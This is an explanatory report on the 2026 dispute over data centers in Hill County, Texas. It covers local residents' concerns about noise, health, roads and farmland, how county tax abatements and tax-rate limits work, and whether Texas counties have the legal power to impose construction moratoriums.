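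Hill County probably had the power to adopt a fire code. The Texas Local Government Code's *Authority to Adopt and Enforce Fire Code* (2026) allows one in any county that has more than 250,000 people or borders a county that does. Hill County is far too small to qualify on its own population, but it borders McLennan County, which includes Waco and had about 260,000 people at the 2020 census. A fire code could require sprinklers, a water supply and space between battery containers, though it could not keep data centers out. It would have had a much stronger legal basis than the moratorium.

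The county's fire services soon faced another problem when resignations left the board of Emergency Services District 1 with two members, too few to hold a vote. The vice president resigned on 18 June, and Brown and the treasurer, Chad Wilson, followed on 23 June, citing harassment and false accusations. The district pays fire departments for each run, and KXXV's *Hill County Commissioners take no action on data centers; ESD Commissioners resign* (2026) quoted one of the remaining members, David Hesselbrock, as saying that it could not approve those payments. Belefanti, in *Hill County ESD1 lacks a quorum, delaying critical decisions*, gave replacing worn tires as an example of what might have to wait.

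Data centers do not seem to have caused the dispute. The Lakelander (2025) had reported the previous December that residents accused the board of poor record-keeping and of leaving about $750,000 unprotected, while a speaker from the Abbott department defended the board. But the resignations strengthened the residents' point about fire protection, since the system was fragile even before it had to cover a large industrial site.

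### Noise and light

Noise was among the earliest complaints. In September 2025 John Gerik, who lived near Abbott, told the commissioners that a proposed 500-acre site would surround his seven acres on three sides, The Lakelander (2025) reported. Holcomb later told FOX 4 that residents' concerns included noise and light pollution.

A data center's noise comes mainly from its cooling fans, refrigeration machines, and any generators or turbines. Unlike traffic noise, it may not let up at night. Dry cooling can ease concerns about water use, but it needs a lot of fans, which can make the noise worse.

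No noise measurements are known from any of the Hill County sites, and levels would depend on the equipment, the layout and the distance. Sound from a single source generally drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Equipment that produces 75 decibels at 100 feet would produce about 51 at 1,600 feet and about 40 at a mile, which is the World Health Organization's guideline for outdoor noise at night in Europe. Walls and quieter fans can shorten that distance a lot. But a large campus has many sources, and a home with equipment on three sides would get more noise than this example suggests.

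Texas law gives people outside cities little protection from noise. The state's disorderly conduct law presumes a noise is unreasonable only if it exceeds 85 decibels after an official has warned whoever is making it. A data center could keep a neighbor awake every night with noise far below that level, which is where federal rules require employers to start protecting workers' hearing.

Light is a simpler problem. The lamps a campus needs for security and night work can change the view for miles in dark countryside. Shields that point the light downward prevent much of the glare, but most Texas counties can't require them. The checklist that the commissioners adopted in June includes questions for developers about noise and lighting, but it sets no limit on either.

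### Air pollution and disease

At the commissioners' meeting on 24 April, resident Linda Pauley spoke of "an increase of cancer", heart conditions and neurological problems, according to KXXV's *Residents attend Hill County data center meetings*. Data centers could not have caused such an increase in Hill County, because no large one was known to be operating there. The evidence that they could cause one in the future is stronger for some diseases than for others, and most of it comes from research on air pollution and noise rather than on data centers.

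The evidence of harm is strongest for heart disease. Burning gas or diesel produces fine particles, directly or through reactions in the air, and long-term exposure to them raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Noise may add to that risk. In its 2018 noise guidelines for Europe, the World Health Organization found that the risk of ischemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, rises by about 8% for every 10-decibel increase in road traffic noise. Nobody knows whether the steady hum of a data center has the same effect.

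The main cancer concern is exhaust. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies diesel exhaust and outdoor air pollution as causes of cancer, chiefly lung cancer, but the risk depends on how much people breathe in and for how long. Backup generators that run only for tests and emergencies produce far less exhaust than engines that run every day, and a gas plant that runs all year needs to be considered separately.

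The evidence on neurological disease is less settled. Many studies have linked air pollution to dementia, but it is harder to show that pollution causes it, and "neurological problems" could cover many conditions. Some people also worry about magnetic fields from electrical equipment. Researchers have found a weak, unexplained link between these fields and childhood leukemia, but the fields fade quickly with distance.

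No well-established study shows higher rates of cancer, heart disease or neurological disease among people because they live near a data center. This is weak evidence of safety, because the largest AI campuses are only a few years old and cancer can take decades to appear. For now, a family near one of the Hill County sites could best judge its risk by how many hours a year the engines and turbines would run, what filters they would have and how far away they would be.

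## Farmland, roads and tax breaks

Residents of Hill County had been complaining to the commissioners about industrial projects for at least four years before the moratorium. The earlier projects were wind and solar farms, and residents objected to them for many of the same reasons they opposed data centers: damaged roads, lost farmland and tax deals that officials negotiated in private. By 2026 some residents saw data centers as a continuation of the same problem, which probably explains why the commissioners included power plants and batteries in the moratorium.

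### Wind and solar farms

In April 2022 a man who lived near Penelope, in the east of the county, told the commissioners that he had wind turbines on one side of his land, power lines on another and solar panels on a third. According to The Lakelander's *County reduces tax breaks offered for energy projects* (2022), he asked them to suspend development until there had been more research and more input from residents. Another resident said developers had pressed him for a year to sign easements, which would have given them rights over part of his land. Four years later the commissioners imposed a similar suspension on data centers.

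Seven residents spoke in January 2024 at a hearing on Hubbard Wind II, a $400 million project with up to 108 turbines. They worried about noise, traffic, wildlife and red warning lights at night. According to The Lakelander's *Second Hubbard wind project draws opposition* (2024), John Blaha of Abbott didn't accept that such projects were inevitable and told the commissioners they could make it "too expensive and not worthwhile" to build in the county. The court approved the project's reinvestment zones 3-1, with Jim Holcomb voting against. Holcomb also cast the only vote that day against a tax abatement for a battery project. In January 2026 he voted against changes to the abatement for a 1,300-acre solar and battery project in the east of the county, according to The Lakelander's *Court approves changes to tax abatement agreement* (2026). He had been voting against tax breaks for energy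 companies for more than two years when he introduced the moratorium.

Fourteen residents spoke against solar, wind and data center development on 24 March 2026. Jana Burch said that she and her husband, a disabled veteran, had moved back to the county for its rural way of life. A plant behind their house that made concrete bases for wind turbines now woke them at 5 a.m. "I have a sick sense that the deals have already been made," she said, according to The Lakelander's *Commissioners support road funding legislation* (2026).

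Burch might still have opposed a quieter data center with better cooling, because she objected to the total amount of industry around her. One resident at the May meeting was in a similar position, with a solar project at one property line and a data center proposed at another.

The fear of losing farmland is harder to support for the county as a whole, although a data center could still surround a particular farm. The four data center projects with known sites cover about 3,400 acres, a little over 0.5% of the county's roughly 614,000 acres. County Judge Shane Brassell said Nexus first reported buying 400 acres and later about 3,000, according to KXXV's *Nexus Data Center withdraws tax break agreement*. Even with the larger figure, the total is under 1%. By comparison, the reinvestment zones for Hubbard Wind II covered 19,400 acres, although the company did not plan to lease all of it and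 farmers can plant around turbines.

### Damaged roads

Much of the construction was in Precinct 3. Its commissioner, Scotty Hawkins, had asked in 2022 why the county should give energy companies anything "if they come in and mess up our roads". On 24 April 2026 Hawkins said that the precinct had a wind farm, a solar farm and now a data center under construction. The Lakelander reported that there were so many trucks that he was having trouble spreading rock on nearby roads. Martin Lake also said the projects were tearing up county roads.

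The county had little money to fix the roads. In March the commissioners passed a resolution asking the state for a larger share of the fuel tax. In it, they said that Texas counties maintain more than half of the state's public road miles, but that their small share of state transportation funding had not changed since 1954. The county had already raised the precincts' share of its general fund from 8% to 12% for the 2026 budget year, according to The Lakelander's *Commissioners finalize county budget tax rate* (2025).

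A county can ask a developer to sign a road-use agreement. In 2024, one company agreed to use only certain roads for a solar project near Penelope and to pay for any damage (The Lakelander's *Commissioners to seek proposals on hazard mitigation plan update* (2024)). NextEra Energy Resources, the developer of Hubbard Wind II, was to put money in escrow for road repairs. But The Lakelander reported that on 26 May 2026 a resident asked why county crews were making repairs that the wind company owed under its abatement agreement. One complaint does not prove that NextEra broke its promise, but it does point to a practical weakness, because the county has to show which trucks caused the damage and then collect the money.

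### Owners who sell and neighbors who stay

Lowell Williams, a third-generation rancher, went to the May meeting to oppose a data center across from his house. He said a developer had offered $56,000 an acre for the land, according to KXXV's *Hill County among the first in Texas to enact a temporary ban*. Williams feared that noise, light and contamination would ruin his plans for his own property.

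RCM Hill agreed to pay even more for the Project Aquila site. Its four contracts totaled more than $80 million for more than 800 acres, or roughly $100,000 an acre. In its complaint, RCM Hill cited county records from 2025 that valued most of the land at $7,100 an acre. The table estimates what the sellers stood to gain, using round figures of 800 acres and $80 million.

| | Per acre | Whole site | Average for each of four sellers |
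|---|---|---|---|
| RCM Hill's price | $100,000 | $80 million | $20 million |
| Appraised value | $7,100 | $5.7 million | $1.4 million |
| Gain before tax | $92,900 | $74.3 million | $18.6 million |

The parcels probably differ in size, so some sellers would have received much more than others. Appraisals can lag behind the market. But even if the land was worth twice its appraised value as a farm, the four sellers would have gained almost $69 million.

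Wind companies had spread their money more widely. NextEra estimated that the two phases of its Hubbard project would pay landowners in Hill and Limestone counties $78 million over 30 years. RCM Hill would have paid four owners slightly more than that, all when the sales closed.

The sales had not closed when the commissioners voted. RCM Hill had spent nearly $1 million on the whole project, including studies and grid applications, so the sellers could have received only a small fraction of the price. RCM Hill argued that only a data center could justify paying so much for the land. If the moratorium had ended the project, the company could have claimed losses, and the sellers would have been left with land worth perhaps a fourteenth of what they expected.

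Holcomb told The Texas Tribune that the moratorium was in "no way, shape or form a push to impair anyone's right" to use their own property as they wished. That is hard to accept, because although landowners could still sell, they probably couldn't get a data center price if nobody could start building for a year.

The case for the sellers is that they owned unzoned land and found a buyer for a lawful use. Their neighbors never paid for a right to keep the land as a farm. By this argument, if the public wants it to stay a farm, the public should buy it or pay the owner to give up the right to develop it. Otherwise a few families bear the whole cost of preserving a view that everyone enjoys.

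Neighbors can answer that they have property rights too. A campus that keeps a rancher awake takes away part of what he owns, while the developer pays someone else. A high land price helps the rancher only if a developer also wants his land and he is willing to leave, but Williams wanted to stay.

Texas law protects neighbors from some of this harm by letting them sue for nuisance when an activity substantially interferes with the use of their land and would unreasonably bother an ordinary person. The Texas Supreme Court set out that test in 2016, in a case about a noisy gas compressor station beside a ranch in Denton County. But a lawsuit is expensive and usually comes after the damage. A Texas appeals court also held in 2008, in a case about a wind farm near Abilene, that neighbors could not sue over the loss of a view alone.

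So the two sides disagreed partly about whether noise, light and the end of a rural way of life counted as harm, and about whether anyone could set limits before construction. At the wind hearing in 2024, Melissa Awtrey, who owned 95 acres in Brandon, said she would not tell other people that they couldn't have the project, "but I don't want it."

Tim Lyness, another speaker at the May meeting, suggested a compromise in which developers would pay for any future clean-up in advance and the county would hold the money until they had done the work. This would protect residents from an abandoned campus without stopping an owner from selling. But it would not reduce noise from an operating campus, and the county could not have required the deposit without a developer's agreement.

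### How a tax abatement works

The usual way to get that kind of agreement was a tax abatement. The process has six main steps, according to Texas Economic Development Council's *Chapter 312* and the 2019 guidelines of Hill County:

1. The commissioners adopt guidelines for abatements, after a public hearing, and resolve to take part. They have to renew the guidelines every two years.
2. A company applies, describing the site, the planned investment and any jobs.
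3. The commissioners hold a public hearing on a reinvestment zone, the area where an abatement could apply. They must find that the project is feasible and would benefit the zone after the abatement ends.
4. They vote to create the zone. This makes the land eligible but does not cut anyone's taxes.
5. The county and the company negotiate.
6. The county gives at least 30 days' public notice of the proposed agreement, including the company's name and the estimated cost of the project. The commissioners then vote in an open meeting.

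An abatement can last up to ten years and applies only to the value that the project adds. School districts can't grant one under this law. Hill County doesn't abate its separate tax for roads and bridges. If a company fails to build what it promised, the county can recover the taxes it gave up.

The residents' complaints about secrecy mostly concerned the negotiation. Texas law allows a commissioners court to discuss an offer to a company in closed session, and it keeps many details of the company's plans confidential until the two sides sign. Residents therefore hear the terms only when the deal is nearly finished. In March, Linda Pauley (spelled Polley in The Lakelander) also objected that agendas used vague project names.

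Nexus added to the distrust. Amy Teal asked why people could not record the company's town hall in November 2025. A Nexus representative said he did not know who had asked people not to record, and that 250 people had attended, The Lakelander reported. An online article described a community partnership between Nexus, Hubbard and Hill County, but Brassell told KXXV that this was not true.

### From the Nexus zone to the April decision

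The commissioners had not yet agreed to any tax break when they approved the Nexus zone on 10 February. Megan Claydon, a senior vice president at Nexus, had told residents in November that the company was not looking for "a free ride". Nexus wanted a ten-year payment in lieu of taxes, a fixed annual amount instead of a tax bill that could change each year. It had not asked any other local government for a tax incentive.

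Nobody has published the amount that Nexus and the county discussed, but an agreement that Freestone County, southeast of Hill County, considered in December 2025 gives some idea of the possible size. Under it, a data center would pay $850,000 a year for ten years on an initial investment of at least $600 million, according to the Freestone County Times article *County commissioners approve reinvestment zone*. At Hill County's tax rate, a $600 million property would owe about $2.7 million a year. The comparison is rough because Freestone has its own tax rate and property loses value over time, but it suggests a large discount.

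On 24 February, Teal argued that Nexus meant to build in Hill County whether or not it got an abatement, so the county had no reason to offer one. Jeff Mashburn said many renewable energy companies had also planned to build regardless. He complained that they had received tens of millions of dollars in incentives and that school districts later had to ask voters to approve bonds, The Lakelander reported.

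Later events supported Teal's argument. Nexus withdrew its abatement request in April without telling the county why. The Lakelander reported that Brassell thought the county's negotiating tactics might have been the reason. Construction continued, and in June the company registered another $400 million building with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. If the county had granted the abatement, it would probably have given up taxes on buildings Nexus was going to put up anyway.

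Holcomb had "mixed emotions" about the withdrawal, even though he had consistently voted against abatements. He told KXXV that the county had hoped to use the agreement to reduce the effects on nearby communities. Without it, Nexus did not have to accept the county's conditions.

On 24 April the commissioners rescinded their tax abatement guidelines. Under the guidelines, negotiations with data centers started at a 100% abatement, which Brassell considered a bad tactic. The commissioners court had been much less generous to energy companies, and in 2022 it cut the abatement for their largest projects from an average of 52% over ten years to 32%.

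The decision stopped all new abatements. State law bars a county from creating a zone and signing an abatement agreement unless it has adopted guidelines, according to an order from Bastrop County. Existing agreements stayed in force. At the same meeting, the commissioners asked state lawmakers for more authority over data centers. The pause on new abatements came eighteen days before the moratorium and was clearly within the commissioners' power, but it did not apply to construction.

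By pausing abatements, the county gave up some leverage over developers. In 2022 Justin Lewis, then the county judge, said the purpose of abatements was to gain some control over energy companies, since state law gave the county no other way to regulate them. A Bastrop County commissioner, David Glass, said much the same about data centers in 2026: "The abatement is really the only tool we have at this time," the Elgin Courier reported. Brassell had heard this argument from other county judges but said abatements had not given Hill County much protection in the past.

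Both views have some merit. An abatement can bind a company to rules on noise, roads or fire protection that the county could not otherwise impose, but only if the company wants the tax break more than it dislikes the rules, and Nexus walked away. The rules also need enforcing, as the complaint about the wind company's road damage suggests. Other counties kept using abatements. In neighboring Bosque County, commissioners discussed renegotiating one for a data center in November 2026 (Belefanti, *Bosque County Commissioners discuss data center tax abatement*, 2026).

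### Would the county's income stay flat?

At the April meeting, commissioners Holcomb and Larry Crumpton also argued that data centers would not bring the county more money for roads and emergency services, even if the companies paid full tax. Texas caps the annual increase in a county's property tax revenue, excluding debt payments, at 3.5% unless voters approve more. The commissioners said a huge new taxpayer would therefore force the county to lower its tax rate, which would reduce residents' bills.

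This is wrong about a new building in its first year, but partly right about what happens afterwards. Chapter 26 of the Texas Tax Code, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a county to calculate a no-new-revenue rate for its operating budget:

**No-new-revenue rate = last year's operating tax ÷ (this year's taxable value − new property value)**

This rate would raise the same amount as last year from property that was on the tax roll in both years. The county can add 3.5% to it without an election. New buildings do not lower the rate because the formula subtracts their value, as the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Tax Rate Calculation* confirms. Their owners still pay the rate once the county sets it, and the county keeps that money on top of the 3.5%.

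Suppose a county has $1 billion of taxable property and taxes it at 40 cents per $100, which raises $4 million. A company then completes a $500 million data center. A year later it installs $500 million of servers, and the year after that the servers lose half their value. The table assumes that the county has no debt, that other property values stay the same, and that the county always sets the highest rate it can without an election.

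| Year | Taxable value | Rate per $100 | County revenue | Tax on a $200,000 home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.00 billion | $0.400 | $4.00 million | $800 |
| New building | $1.50 billion | $0.414 | $6.21 million | $828 |
| Servers added a year later | $2.00 billion | $0.321 | $6.43 million | $643 |
| Servers lose half their value | $1.75 billion | $0.380 | $6.65 million | $760 |

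The new building increases the county's revenue by 55%. If the law did not subtract new property, revenue would rise only to $4.14 million, roughly what Holcomb and Crumpton predicted. The county also keeps the gain in later years because each year's calculation starts from the previous year's total.

Equipment counts as new property only if it is inside a new building, so servers that a company installs later, including replacements, count as ordinary property. They push the tax rate down, and the county's revenue grows by just 3.5%. This matters for data centers because the servers can be worth more than the building. Homeowners get a lower tax bill at first, but it rises again as the servers lose value.

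Holcomb and Crumpton were therefore right to worry about a campus whose value would keep changing after it opened, but wrong to suggest that the county would gain nothing. Brassell hoped for lower taxes for residents, but that was uncertain, because the law allows commissioners either to cut the tax rate or to keep the money when a new building first comes onto the roll.

For the 2026 budget year, Hill County commissioners set a property tax rate of 45.2647 cents per $100, a tiny fraction of a cent below the limit. They expected property tax revenue to rise by more than $2.5 million, including over $1.7 million from new property. At the same rate, one $400 million Nexus building would bring in about $1.8 million a year if the county appraised it at its construction cost, about as much as all the new property in that budget.

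The limit applies to the county's revenue, not to individual tax bills. In the same budget, the tax on an average home rose 18%, from $746 to $882. The tax rate rose 11.5%, probably because other property on the tax roll had lost value or the county used one of the formula's special allowances.

Public.Law's *Tex. Tax Code Section 26.063* describes an allowance that lets small governments raise $500,000 more than the no-new-revenue amount without an automatic election, even if that is an increase of more than 3.5%. The allowance helps only governments that raise less than about $14.3 million in operating tax. Hill County probably raises more, since its general fund took in $18.7 million from all sources in six months.

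When an abatement ends, the property that becomes taxable counts as new in the calculation, even if it is ten years old. The county could then gain revenue from servers that would otherwise have only lowered its rate, although they might be worth very little by then. Holcomb may have had effects like this in mind when he told KXXV that the Nexus deal was "very complex" and mentioned the no-new-revenue rate.

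### Taxes, schools and jobs

Developers asked the commissioners to reject the moratorium, arguing that data centers would bring money for schools and roads. The best local evidence for their case is the City of Hillsboro's general comparison, which covers jobs, taxes and pay.

| | Typical data center | Typical large factory |
|---|---|---|
| Annual property tax at full value | $24 million | $3 million |
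| Permanent jobs | 50 to 80 | 350 to 500 |
| Annual payroll | $5 million | $22 million |

The data center pays eight times as much tax as the factory and has about a seventh as many workers. Burch and other residents were right that it would bring few permanent jobs, although those jobs would pay more on average, about $62,000 to $100,000 a year compared with $44,000 to $63,000 at the factory. The city also lists heavy truck traffic as a drawback of the factory but not of the data center. A data center may not bring heavy truck traffic once it opens, but the complaints in Precinct 3 were about construction.

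Nexus expected construction to create about 2,500 jobs over several years. Many of the workers on a project that size would probably come from outside the county. Nexus also said that some permanent jobs would be open to local people without highly technical skills, but did not say how many.

School districts would gain less from data centers than the promise of new tax money suggests. Texas reduces its aid to a district as the district's property wealth grows, and it can take back part of a wealthy district's local revenue. Much of the extra tax for teachers and daily costs would therefore save the state money. The district would keep the taxes it charges to repay bonds, so a data center could make a new school building much cheaper for other taxpayers. This also partly answers Mashburn's complaint about school bonds, because a county abatement does not reduce what a company pays the school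 district.

The developers had a better argument on roads. At the 2026 rate, the owner of a $400 million building would pay about $260,000 a year in the county's road and bridge tax, even with a full abatement of other county taxes. But that is only about half of the $540,000 that the commissioners agreed in April to spend on one asphalt-recycling machine. Most of the tax would also arrive after construction, when trucks had already done much of the damage.

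Lake pointed out that data centers also get a break from the state sales tax. Williams reported in *Texas leaders question data center tax breaks* (2026) that by July, lawmakers were reconsidering this tax break because it had cost the state far more than they first projected. Hill County residents would share that cost as state taxpayers even if the county never granted another abatement.

Because a data center employs few people, most of its lasting benefit to a county is the property tax. A $3 billion campus outside city limits would owe Hill County about $13.6 million a year at the 2026 rate. With the 100% abatement that the old guidelines offered as a starting point, it would owe about $1.9 million, all for roads and bridges.

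## Whether a Texas county may pause construction

Hill County could tax a data center but had very little authority over whether one was built. The commissioners adopted the moratorium anyway and rescinded it 23 days later, before any judge ruled on it. The order was probably unlawful, as the county attorney had warned, although the question was less settled than the developers suggested.

### The case against the power

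RCM Hill argued in its complaint that the moratorium was void. The argument has four steps:

1. A Texas county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives it, either in express words or by necessary implication.
2. No law expressly allows a county to impose a moratorium on construction.
3. None of the powers that counties do have necessarily implies one.
4. The order was therefore ultra vires, meaning that the commissioners had no legal power to adopt it.

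The Texas constitution gives a commissioners court only those powers over county business that the constitution itself or state law confers. In *Canales v. Laughlin* (1948), the Texas Supreme Court held that these powers do not amount to a general authority to run the county's affairs, so commissioners need a specific law that supports what they want to do. Matthew Wilson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, told KERA News (2026) that counties are "entirely subservient to state government".

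*State v. Hollins* (2020) shows how strictly the court applies the rule. The Harris County clerk planned to mail applications for postal ballots to every registered voter, more than two million people. State law required clerks to send the form to voters who asked for it but did not mention sending it to others. The court ruled that the clerk lacked the power to do so. Under the older cases it relied on, an implied power must be "indispensable" to something the law expressly authorizes, and "not simply convenient". A court that has a reasonable doubt about whether a power exists must rule against the county.

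Many Texas cities, by contrast, have home rule, meaning they have adopted their own charters and can generally do anything that state or federal law doesn't forbid. According to *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control* (Ma, 2026), land experts thought cities could have more success than counties because cities could use zoning to ban data centers.

The Texas statute on development moratoriums covers only cities. It allows a city to temporarily stop accepting applications and issuing permits, but a pause on commercial property generally expires after 90 days and can't last more than 180. Hill County's order could have lasted twelve months, about twice that maximum. If the order had been lawful, a rural county with no zoning would have had more freedom to halt commercial construction than a city with a planning department, which the Legislature is unlikely to have intended.

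### The 2023 opinion on solar farms

The closest official guidance came from a dispute over solar farms in Franklin County, in northeast Texas. The commissioners there were considering a moratorium on building and operating commercial solar facilities and on testing sites for them. The county attorney, Landon Ramsay, advised them that they had no such power, then asked the state attorney general to confirm it.

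Angela Colmenero, who was filling in as Texas attorney general while Ken Paxton awaited an impeachment trial, replied in *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) that she had found no statute specifically authorizing a county moratorium on solar facilities. She then considered two kinds of county power that might support one indirectly.

The draft moratorium relied on the county's control of its roads. State law gives counties "general control" over county roads, but the Texas Supreme Court held in 2003 that this phrase covers only matters related to public travel. Colmenero concluded that a court would probably strike down a moratorium based on road powers if it regulated more than the use of roads.

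A Franklin County commissioner pointed instead to a public health statute, which allows a county to "enforce any law" reasonably necessary to protect public health. Colmenero read "enforce" to mean applying an existing law. By contrast, the road statute allows counties to "make and enforce" rules, so the Legislature knew how to grant both powers. This reading is a serious problem for Hill County, whose commissioners cited public health and safety as reasons for their order.

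Colmenero also noted that a moratorium usually suspends an existing permit or approval process. Hill County required no building permits, so it had almost nothing to suspend. Its order worked more like a temporary ban with a waiver for projects the commissioners chose to allow.

An attorney general's opinion does not bind a court and cannot void a county order by itself. But Texas judges often find these opinions persuasive, and Colmenero's rests on Supreme Court cases that do bind lower courts. Gary E. Smith, a lawyer for Franklin County residents who were suing to stop solar companies, said such an opinion had "no legal effect whatsoever", according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023). Smith believed a properly drafted moratorium could still stand, but he understated the opinion's weight.

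Colmenero's opinion is narrower than some accounts of it suggest. The Texas Association of Counties, which advises county officials, answered "No" in *Can a county adopt and enforce a moratorium regarding commercial solar projects?* (2024). But Colmenero had expressly declined to consider whether a county's other regulatory powers might support a moratorium, which left Hill County some room to argue that they did.

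### The case for the county

Robert Paterson, who specializes in land use at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that Hill County was on "good grounds" because the moratorium had an end date and county leaders had said they needed to study risks to public health and safety. He also said it was unclear whether counties could adopt moratoriums, because Texas had no "good test case".

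Paterson's two reasons would help most in a dispute over whether the moratorium was fair to landowners. In 2002, for example, the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle owners to compensation. But the agency that imposed that halt had the power to regulate land use. Hill County had to show that it had such power, because an order that no law authorizes is void even if it is short and well-intentioned.

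Paterson seems to be right that no Texas court had decided the question. This doesn't help the county much, because under the rule the court repeated in *Hollins*, a county has to remove any reasonable doubt that it has the power.

To pause construction legally, Hill County would have needed to base the moratorium on a particular statute. RCM Hill said that the order referred vaguely to public welfare and did not identify a statute. The table shows the powers that come closest to authorizing a moratorium.

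| County power | What it allows | Why it falls short of a general pause |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Traffic rules, load limits and permits for driveways onto county roads | Does not cover construction on private land |
| Subdivisions and drainage | Standards for streets and drainage when an owner divides land | Does not cover how the owner uses the land |
| Floodplains | Permits and building standards in areas likely to flood | Does not cover land outside those areas |
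| Fire code | Sprinklers, water supply and other safety measures in commercial buildings | A building that meets the code can go ahead |

The county could have used its road powers to address some of the residents' complaints about truck damage. A county can set load limits if the state transportation department agrees, and it can require a bond for certain overweight-vehicle permits. But it can't require a county permit if the operator already has one from the state. These powers could make construction slower or more expensive, but they don't let a county forbid it.

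Subdivision rules apply when an owner divides land, for example into lots for houses. RCM Hill was combining four neighboring parcels for Project Aquila, so the rules might not have applied. The state law that gives counties broader subdivision powers generally bars them from using those powers to decide whether land is for business or industry, or to limit the size and number of buildings, so counties generally could not use them to impose a moratorium on data centers.

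Floodplain law goes further by allowing local governments to restrict development on land exposed to flooding. It might have supported a pause for part of a site beside a creek, but could not have supported one for every data center in the county.

A fire code was Hill County's most promising basis for a pause, since the county probably had the power to adopt one. The commissioners could have argued that they needed time to write the code and that any data center started in the meantime would escape it. This is a good practical reason, and a city might well rely on it, but a county can pause construction only if the pause is indispensable to adopting the code. Kendall and Guadalupe counties had already adopted fire codes, apparently without a moratorium.

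The fire-code statute also makes it difficult to argue that the Legislature meant to allow a twelve-month pause. When a county requires a building permit under its fire code, it has 30 days to grant or refuse the permit. If it does neither, the law treats the application as approved.

The order's breadth would also have been a problem. It stopped construction regardless of a project's location, design or effect on roads, and covered solar farms and power plants as well as data centers. Even if a judge had accepted that one of these powers implied the authority to pause construction briefly, the judge would probably have allowed a pause for far fewer projects.

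### Hood County's special law

Hood County had a better claim than Hill County to the power to pause construction, but decided not to use it. In 1999 the Legislature gave Hood County special powers over development in its unincorporated areas to protect the land that drains into Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. Since 2000 the county has required development permits under that law, Chapter 231, Subchapter K, of the Texas Local Government Code.

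In December 2025 the county's development commission, a citizen advisory group, recommended a temporary halt to types of development that the existing rules did not cover. The Hood County Commissioners Court (2026) considered a draft order for a pause of up to six months on new applications for industrial projects, including data centers. It differed from Hill County's order in several important ways:

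| | Hood County's draft | Hill County's order |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | Six months | Twelve months |
| Legal basis | The 1999 watershed law | No statute identified, according to RCM Hill |
| What it would stop | New applications under an existing permit system | The start of construction |
| Who was exempt | Projects with complete applications | Existing projects |
| Test for a waiver | Loss of a vested right or of all economically viable use, or proof that the project was not industrial | No clear standard, according to RCM Hill |

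The draft also set deadlines for waiver requests and required the county to hire environmental and planning consultants. It was clearly written with a court challenge in mind. Because Hood County already reviewed plans and issued permits, its pause would have been a moratorium in the usual sense that Colmenero described.

The draft listed ways the county could protect the watershed, such as limiting the size of buildings and the share of a lot they could cover, but it did not list a moratorium. Hood County would therefore also have had to rely on an implied power. But it is easier to argue that a county rewriting its permit rules has to stop issuing permits under the old ones than that a county without permits can stop construction altogether.

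The commissioners met for eight hours on 10 February 2026. Before they voted on the moratorium, the county attorney told them about a letter that State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican, had sent to Attorney General Paxton that day. Bettencourt and State Representative Jared Patterson, who also signed it, asked Paxton to investigate any county that adopted a moratorium and to explore legal action against it. The commissioners rejected the moratorium 3-2, with Dave Eagle and Nannette Samuelson voting for it, The Texas Tribune reported. Bettencourt later said that the state could not let counties block growth with "a crazy patchwork quilt" of rules.

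The letter relied on House Bill 2559, a 2025 law regulating city moratoriums that Patterson wrote and Bettencourt sponsored in the Senate. The two said they would have included counties in the bill if counties had the power to impose moratoriums, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers*. This is some evidence of what two of HB 2559's main supporters believed, but it can't show what the Legislature meant by a different law in 1999. The Dallas Observer quoted Bettencourt's statement that a county moratorium was "not permissible under HB 2559". That overstates the law's effect, because a law about cities doesn't prohibit anything a county does. The county's difficulty was finding a law that allowed a moratorium.

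State Representative Shelby Slawson made a better argument for Hood County. In Texas Scorecard's *Lawmakers Respond to Hood County Data Center Controversy*, she called Bettencourt and Patterson "technically correct" about counties in general but said they had overlooked the watershed law and cited an attorney general's opinion that did not apply to Hood County. But the county's own advisers (the county attorney, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm) all concluded that it could not impose a moratorium, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Pressures DA on Appraisal District Audit*.

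The proposal returned on 24 February but did not pass, and the county decided to ask Paxton for an opinion. The Texas Tribune reported that the proposal failed again by the same vote, while KERA News (2026) reported that the commissioners asked for the opinion instead of voting again. Commissioner Kevin Andrews, who opposed a moratorium, later told The Texas Tribune that he had been elected to represent residents' views but also had to follow the law and "not get the county sued".

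### The rules Hood County adopted instead

In March the Hood County commissioners unanimously tightened their development rules. They cut the share of an industrial site that buildings, parking lots and other structures could cover from 50% to 10%. They also required developers to disclose more about water, energy and drainage. Matt Long, a member of the development commission who helped write the rules, said the aim was to make them strict "so none of them come".

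These rules might keep out more data centers than a six-month pause would have, and they have a firmer legal basis because the watershed law covers how much of a lot a developer can build on. But a developer could quote Long's comment in court to argue that the commissioners were using a law about lakes and rivers to exclude an industry they disliked. Ryan Hughes, the developer of Comanche Circle, argued in April that Hood County had no power even to require a concept plan.

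In a related case in July, a Hood County judge dismissed a lawsuit over two proposed data centers, which allowed the county to keep reviewing them (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). The projects were apparently Project Red and Project Yellow, which together cover 677 acres beside two existing power plants. The commissioners had twice delayed votes on them while asking for more information, and a developer had sued over the delay.

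The ruling suggests that a county with a permit system can take some time to use it. It doesn't establish that a county can stop taking applications, because Hood County never adopted a moratorium for the judge to rule on. A trial judge's decision also doesn't bind other courts. *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*, an article by the advocacy group Texas Policy Research, later referred to an appeal in Hood County. An appeals court decision would carry more weight, but it might depend on the watershed law or Hood County's permit rules, neither of which applies in Hill County.

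### The position in December 2026

Hood County and Delta County, a rural county in northeast Texas, both asked Paxton about moratoriums, and the Texas Secretary of State published their requests together in March 2026. Hood County asked whether it could declare a moratorium on industrial development. Delta County asked seven questions about whether counties have any authority to impose moratoriums on solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and data centers, according to the Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests*.

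Delta County's questions matter more for Hill County because they concern the powers of counties in general and cover temporary moratoriums as well as indefinite ones. E&E News' *North Texas county explores data center moratorium* noted that an opinion on Hood County might not apply statewide. Paxton could accept Hood County's argument because of that county's special law and still reject the same argument from Hill County.

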